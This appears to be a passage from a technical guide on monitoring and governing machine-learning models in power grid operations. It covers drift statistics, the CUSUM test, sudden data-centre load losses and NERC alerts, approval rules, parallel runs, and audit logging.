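Suppose the example model misses 0.05 percent of unstable contingencies when wind and solar supply up to 40 percent of load, and 0.3 percent when they supply more. In the year of the tests, wind and solar supplied more than 40 percent for a tenth of the time. If unstable contingencies are equally common above and below that level, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.075 percent, which meets the target of 0.1 percent. Then new wind farms raise the time above 40 percent to 35 percent of the year. The average becomes 0.65 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.14 percent. The model now fails its target, although nobody has changed it and the grid has stayed within the domain.

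To notice this, the company can compare recent records with those behind the test results. A common measure is

D = max over v of |F_new(v) − F_old(v)|

where F(v) is the share of records in which the quantity is at most *v*. Here the share of records at or below 40 percent fell from 90 to 65 percent, so D is at least 0.25. Successive grid records resemble each other, so the usual significance tables for D would call almost any difference significant. It is better to calculate D between pairs of earlier years. If it never exceeded 0.08 there, 0.25 calls for a review.

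Reviewers can then recalculate the average miss rate with the new weights, as above, without any new test cases. This recalculation matters because many shifts are harmless. *Learning to Test* describes two simulated mechanical systems in which a test that used only the inputs raised an alarm every time, even when the shift had not made the system unsafe.

### The 2020 lockdowns and the cumulative-sum test

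In the spring of 2020, governments closed offices, schools and factories to slow the spread of COVID-19. Load forecasting models trained on earlier years lost accuracy, because the load on a mild Tuesday in April was no longer what it had been in those years. A domain based on weather, season and type of day would still have included that Tuesday, since the inputs were ordinary and only their relation to the load had changed.

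Detecting this kind of change requires outcomes. Forecasters get them quickly, since meters show the true load soon after each forecast. The cumulative-sum test adds up small errors that point the same way:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the forecast error on day *t*, divided by its usual standard deviation, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold *h*. In the invented series below, *k* is 0.5, *h* is 4, and consumption falls from day 5. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

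| Day | Error | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 is negative | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 − 0.5 is negative | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 is negative | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.1 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.5 + 2.1 − 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 3.1 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.8 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 5.1 (alarm) |

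The alarm comes on the fifth day of the change. An alarm triggered only by a single error of three standard deviations would not have gone off at any point. A second sum with the signs reversed detects forecasts that are too low. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the pair of sums gives a false alarm about once every 168 days. Raising *h* to 5 extends this to about 465 days and delays detection of a 1.5-standard-deviation shift by only about a day.

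Real errors are not independent, because a heatwave can spoil a whole week of forecasts. The company should run the test on data from several past years and choose an *h* that gives a tolerable number of false alarms. It should also check whether the error came from the weather forecast. Tami Wilson, chief financial officer of the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that one degree of error in the weather forecast can swing the utility's power needs by about 100 megawatts. The company can remove this part of the error by rerunning the load model with the actual weather, then apply the test to what remains.

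How fast a forecast recovers depends on its design. A model that takes last week's load as an input starts to correct itself after a week. A model that uses only the calendar and the weather stays wrong until its developers retrain it, and ordinary retraining may barely help, because two weeks of lockdown are only 1.3 percent of a three-year history. Developers can instead halve each day's weight every 14 days, so that the latest two weeks carry half of the total weight. The model then adapts quickly, but it gives almost no weight to last winter and will be wrong again when the offices reopen.

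The same lockdown would affect the example model differently because that model receives the load as an input, so a lower load does not by itself make its labels wrong. But low demand raises the share of wind and solar, so the lockdown would shift operating conditions within the stated ranges, and possibly beyond them.

The relation that the example model has learned can also change, for instance when a power station gets new control settings and becomes less stable at the same output. The model's labels can be checked only against simulations. With about 2 unstable contingencies per cycle and a miss rate of 0.1 percent, simulating 40 of the 490 "stable" labels in each cycle should find a wrong one about every three weeks, or about one a day if the miss rate rises to 2 percent. Several different wrong labels in one week are therefore a good reason to withdraw the model. This check works only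 if somebody has entered the new control settings in the simulator.

### Computing loads that vanish within seconds

Neither comparison detects new kinds of behaviour on the grid, such as data centres disconnecting themselves when the voltage dips. Data centres and other large computing loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, have already caused sudden losses of load in the United States.

On 10 July 2024, a series of six faults in northern Virginia coincided with the loss of about 1,500 megawatts of load. NERC's *Incident Review* found it was all data-centre load. The American Public Power Association reports that the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. The data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* describes one such control, which counts voltage dips. After three within a minute, it takes the data centre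 off the grid until staff reconnect it manually. Most of the lasting load reduction on 10 July came with the third dip.

A model trained on earlier data may have no way to represent this behaviour. Grid simulations have often described a load with a formula such as

P = P₀ × (V / V₀)^a

where P₀ is the normal load, V/V₀ is the voltage as a fraction of normal, and *a* describes how strongly the load responds. With *a* = 1, a load of 1,000 megawatts falls to 700 when the voltage dips to 70 percent, and returns to 1,000 when the voltage recovers. A data centre that has counted three dips falls to zero and stays there. The formula contains no counter, no threshold and no rule for reconnecting, so no choice of *a* can reproduce this.

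The example model has further gaps. Its input gives the load at a substation in megawatts but does not distinguish homes from servers. The input covers only one moment at a time, so the model cannot count how many dips occurred in the last minute. If its 500 contingencies are all losses of lines and generators, it has no label for the sudden loss of a group of data centres. On the 50-hertz grid from the earlier frequency example, losing 1,500 megawatts of load would initially make the frequency rise at 1.5 hertz per second.

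Knowing where the fault occurred may not be enough either. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) describes data centres that share one computing task. When a voltage dip interrupts the task at one site, demand also falls at sites the dip never reached, though NERC notes that this effect is not well documented. A commentary in POWER Magazine attributes part of the problem to copied designs, because data centres with the same protection settings trip together. Some sites will also change their demand deliberately. Utility Dive reports that in a British test, software cut the power use of an AI load by more than a third in under a minute. This can help a grid in trouble, but older data does not contain this response either.

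The events have grown larger. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, lists another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025 and its largest so far on 22 July 2026. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, puts the 2026 loss at roughly 3,000 megawatts, and Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts it at 3,800. PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. The loss followed a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which the line's protection cleared normally, and the chair of PJM's operating committee thinks the data centres disconnect too early. A company that had added this parameter to its domain in 2024, with a range up to 1,500 megawatts, would already have had to revise that range.

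### The Level 3 alert

On 4 May 2026, NERC sent grid companies a Level 3 alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). An earlier alert had shown that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for the risks of computing loads. The new one sets out seven actions. It is not a reliability standard, and companies face no penalty for not taking them, but they had to acknowledge the alert within a week and report on their progress by 3 August.

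Planners should collect data from each site, including:

- its lowest and highest demand, and how fast that demand can rise or fall
- the split between computers and cooling
- the settings of its backup power supply
- the voltage and frequency at which it disconnects, and when it reconnects
- what it does, for example AI training or cryptocurrency mining

The alert's minimum standard for simulating these loads is PERC1, a model of equipment that stops drawing power and later reconnects. The alert also calls for planners to add credible losses of computing load to their contingency lists. Each new contingency adds an output to a learned screening model, so developers have to retrain and retest the model.

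The alert also suggests a way to detect a missing parameter, because it calls for recorders that capture how computing sites behave during disturbances. After each real fault, engineers can simulate the same fault and compare the result with the recording. If the simulation shows load dipping by 200 megawatts for half a second, but the recording shows a drop of 1,500 megawatts for an hour, something is missing from the simulator and probably from the domain. Engineers looking for such cases should not rely on an archive of "load loss" events, which could omit them because NERC's formal definitions of load loss exclude reductions by customers' own voltage-sensitive equipment.

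This comparison works only after a fault. Requests for new connections give earlier warning, and the list of site data is a good source of candidate parameters. Like the Irish operators, the example company could limit the load that a single fault may disconnect. This limit would be the seventh condition, and might be set at 400 megawatts if the training simulations go up to that amount.

Binding rules for computing loads are on the way. In July, Patel reported that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had directed NERC to file mandatory standards (*FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The proposed standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load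 Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

### Judging stability before any outcomes exist

When conditions have just changed, a company has data on the new conditions but not yet on how the system responds to them. *Learning to Test* addresses this problem using past cases with records of both the conditions and the response. A neural network learns to compress the conditions into a few numbers between 0 and 1 that keep the information relevant to the response. These numbers have one typical distribution, R₀, in stable cases and another, R₁, in unstable cases.

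The central assumption is that R₀ and R₁ stay the same under the new conditions and only the mix changes. If *p* is the new share of unstable cases, the distribution of all the new cases is

Q = (1 − p) × R₀ + p × R₁

The software can observe Q without running simulations. Suppose 10 percent of stable cases and 90 percent of unstable ones have a value above 0.5. If *p* is the share of new cases that are unstable, the share of new cases above 0.5 is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the company tolerates 5 percent unstable cases, the share above 0.5 should be at most 14 percent. If it is 26 percent, *p* must be 20 percent. The actual test compares whole distributions and sets its alarm threshold by drawing many samples from acceptable mixtures.

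The experiment used 12,852 simulated cases on the 39-bus grid and a tolerance of 5 percent. The test kept false alarms at the permitted 10 percent and missed the change 1 percent of the time when 20 percent of the new cases were unstable. A test based on an ordinary classifier's predictions raised an alarm every time, even when every new case was stable.

The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers created the "new conditions" by mixing stable and unstable cases from the same dataset in different proportions, which guaranteed that their central assumption held. They also prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since two systems can produce identical past data and still differ in whether they are safe under new conditions. Data centres that disconnect during a fault could well violate the researchers' assumption, because they change what an unstable case looks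 like.

The test also judges a batch of cases rather than a single operating point, and a tolerance of 5 percent is much too loose for a control room. The researchers recommend counting unstable cases in simulations when a company can run them. The owner of the example model can, so the method would at most help it decide when to run more.

### Reviews, approvals and running two versions

A company should review the domain at least once a year, and its approval should lapse if nobody does. Some events should trigger a review immediately:

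- a drift alarm, or several wrong "stable" labels in a week
- a recorded fault that the simulator cannot reproduce
- a new line, a retired power station or a large new customer
- new software or settings in the state estimator, the meters or the simulator
- conditions that repeatedly put the model outside its domain

NERC's alert has a useful list of changes at customers' sites that planners should treat as possible triggers for new studies: growth of a computing load, new settings in its electrical equipment, and conversion to a very different use. A data warehouse that becomes an AI training site may keep the same connection and peak demand, so a rule based only on megawatts would miss the change. The company should also add up small sites. NERC is working to register computing loads of 20 megawatts or more, but ten 19-megawatt sites with the same protection settings can together disconnect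 190 megawatts.

Narrowing a domain should be easier than widening it. Any shift supervisor should be able to withdraw the model or exclude a topology immediately, because the worst result is some extra simulation. Widening it should require test evidence for the added conditions and a signature from someone who neither developed the model nor gains from its wider use. Operators should have a say, since they know which conditions are about to become common.

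| Change | Evidence needed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range, or a topology removed | None | Shift supervisor, at once |
| Retraining, same domain | Full test on new cases, then a parallel run | Independent reviewer |
| Wider range, or a topology added | Tests of the added part; if the model was retrained, of the old part too | Independent reviewer and head of operations |
| New parameter or new contingency | New simulations, training and tests | As for a new model |
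| New software that supplies the inputs | Replay of archived cycles; a full review if any label changes | Independent reviewer |
| More authority for the model | A new analysis of what an error could cause | As for a new model |

Retraining needs approval even when the domain stays the same, because a new version can be better on average and still miss cases that the old one caught. The tests should therefore include every known error from earlier versions.

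In a parallel run, the new version receives live inputs, but the control room uses only the old version's labels. Each version produces 144,000 labels a day. If they disagree on 0.1 percent, simulating all 144 disagreements takes one processor 72 minutes, and each simulation shows which version was right. Engineers should also simulate a random sample of the contingencies that both versions label "stable", in case both are wrong. A month of parallel running in autumn is weak evidence of how the new version will perform in January, so the company should also replay archived inputs from other seasons. It should set the length of the run and the pass mark beforehand.

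The old version of the model should remain available after the switch, but it is a valid replacement only while its domain still describes the grid. If the company retrained the model because of new data centres, going back to the old version would bring back the error that retraining corrected, so the control room should use the simulation fallback instead.

### Records that allow someone to reconstruct an exit

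After an incident, an investigator has to establish when the grid left the domain, whether the software noticed, and what people did next. The behaviour of an AI system depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as on the model, as Dvorackova (2026) notes in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, a general article on AI software. Keeping a copy of the model is therefore not enough. For every five-minute cycle, the company should store:

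- the inputs as they arrived, with the time of measurement and the time of arrival
- the versions of the model, the input software, the domain and the thresholds
- the value and result of each domain condition, and the score of each monitor
- all 500 labels, and which of them the control room used
- every switch to or from the fallback, with its cause
- the messages sent to operators, their confirmations and their actions
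- the results of any simulations that later checked the labels

The software must store this for all cycles, not only for those with an alarm. On the Sunday with the split busbar, a weak monitor might have raised no alarm, and an investigator would need the ordinary records to discover that the model had left its domain. A year of inputs fills only about 4.2 gigabytes if the model takes 5,000 numbers of 8 bytes each. All the computers need synchronised clocks, and the log should sit on a machine that the model's software cannot alter.

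To test whether the records are good enough, an engineer picks a past cycle at random every few months and reruns it from the log alone. If the rerun does not produce the same 500 labels, the log is missing something.

Many utilities would probably fail this exercise. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, though this is one person's judgement, not a survey finding. An opinion article in Utility Dive about AI tools for network security advises utilities to ask vendors, before signing a contract, how the system documents each decision as it happens. It warns that an explanation put together after the auditors arrive may be worse than admitting there is none.

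In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which it will compare with common governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utility Dive reports that the commission concedes the extent of AI use in the state's utilities is unclear, and that it lists "functional brittleness" among the risks. The commission has not yet published any findings. A utility could complete the inventory without stating the conditions in which each model is valid, so the commission would learn more if it asked for each model's written domain, the date the domain was last reviewed and the log of exits from it.
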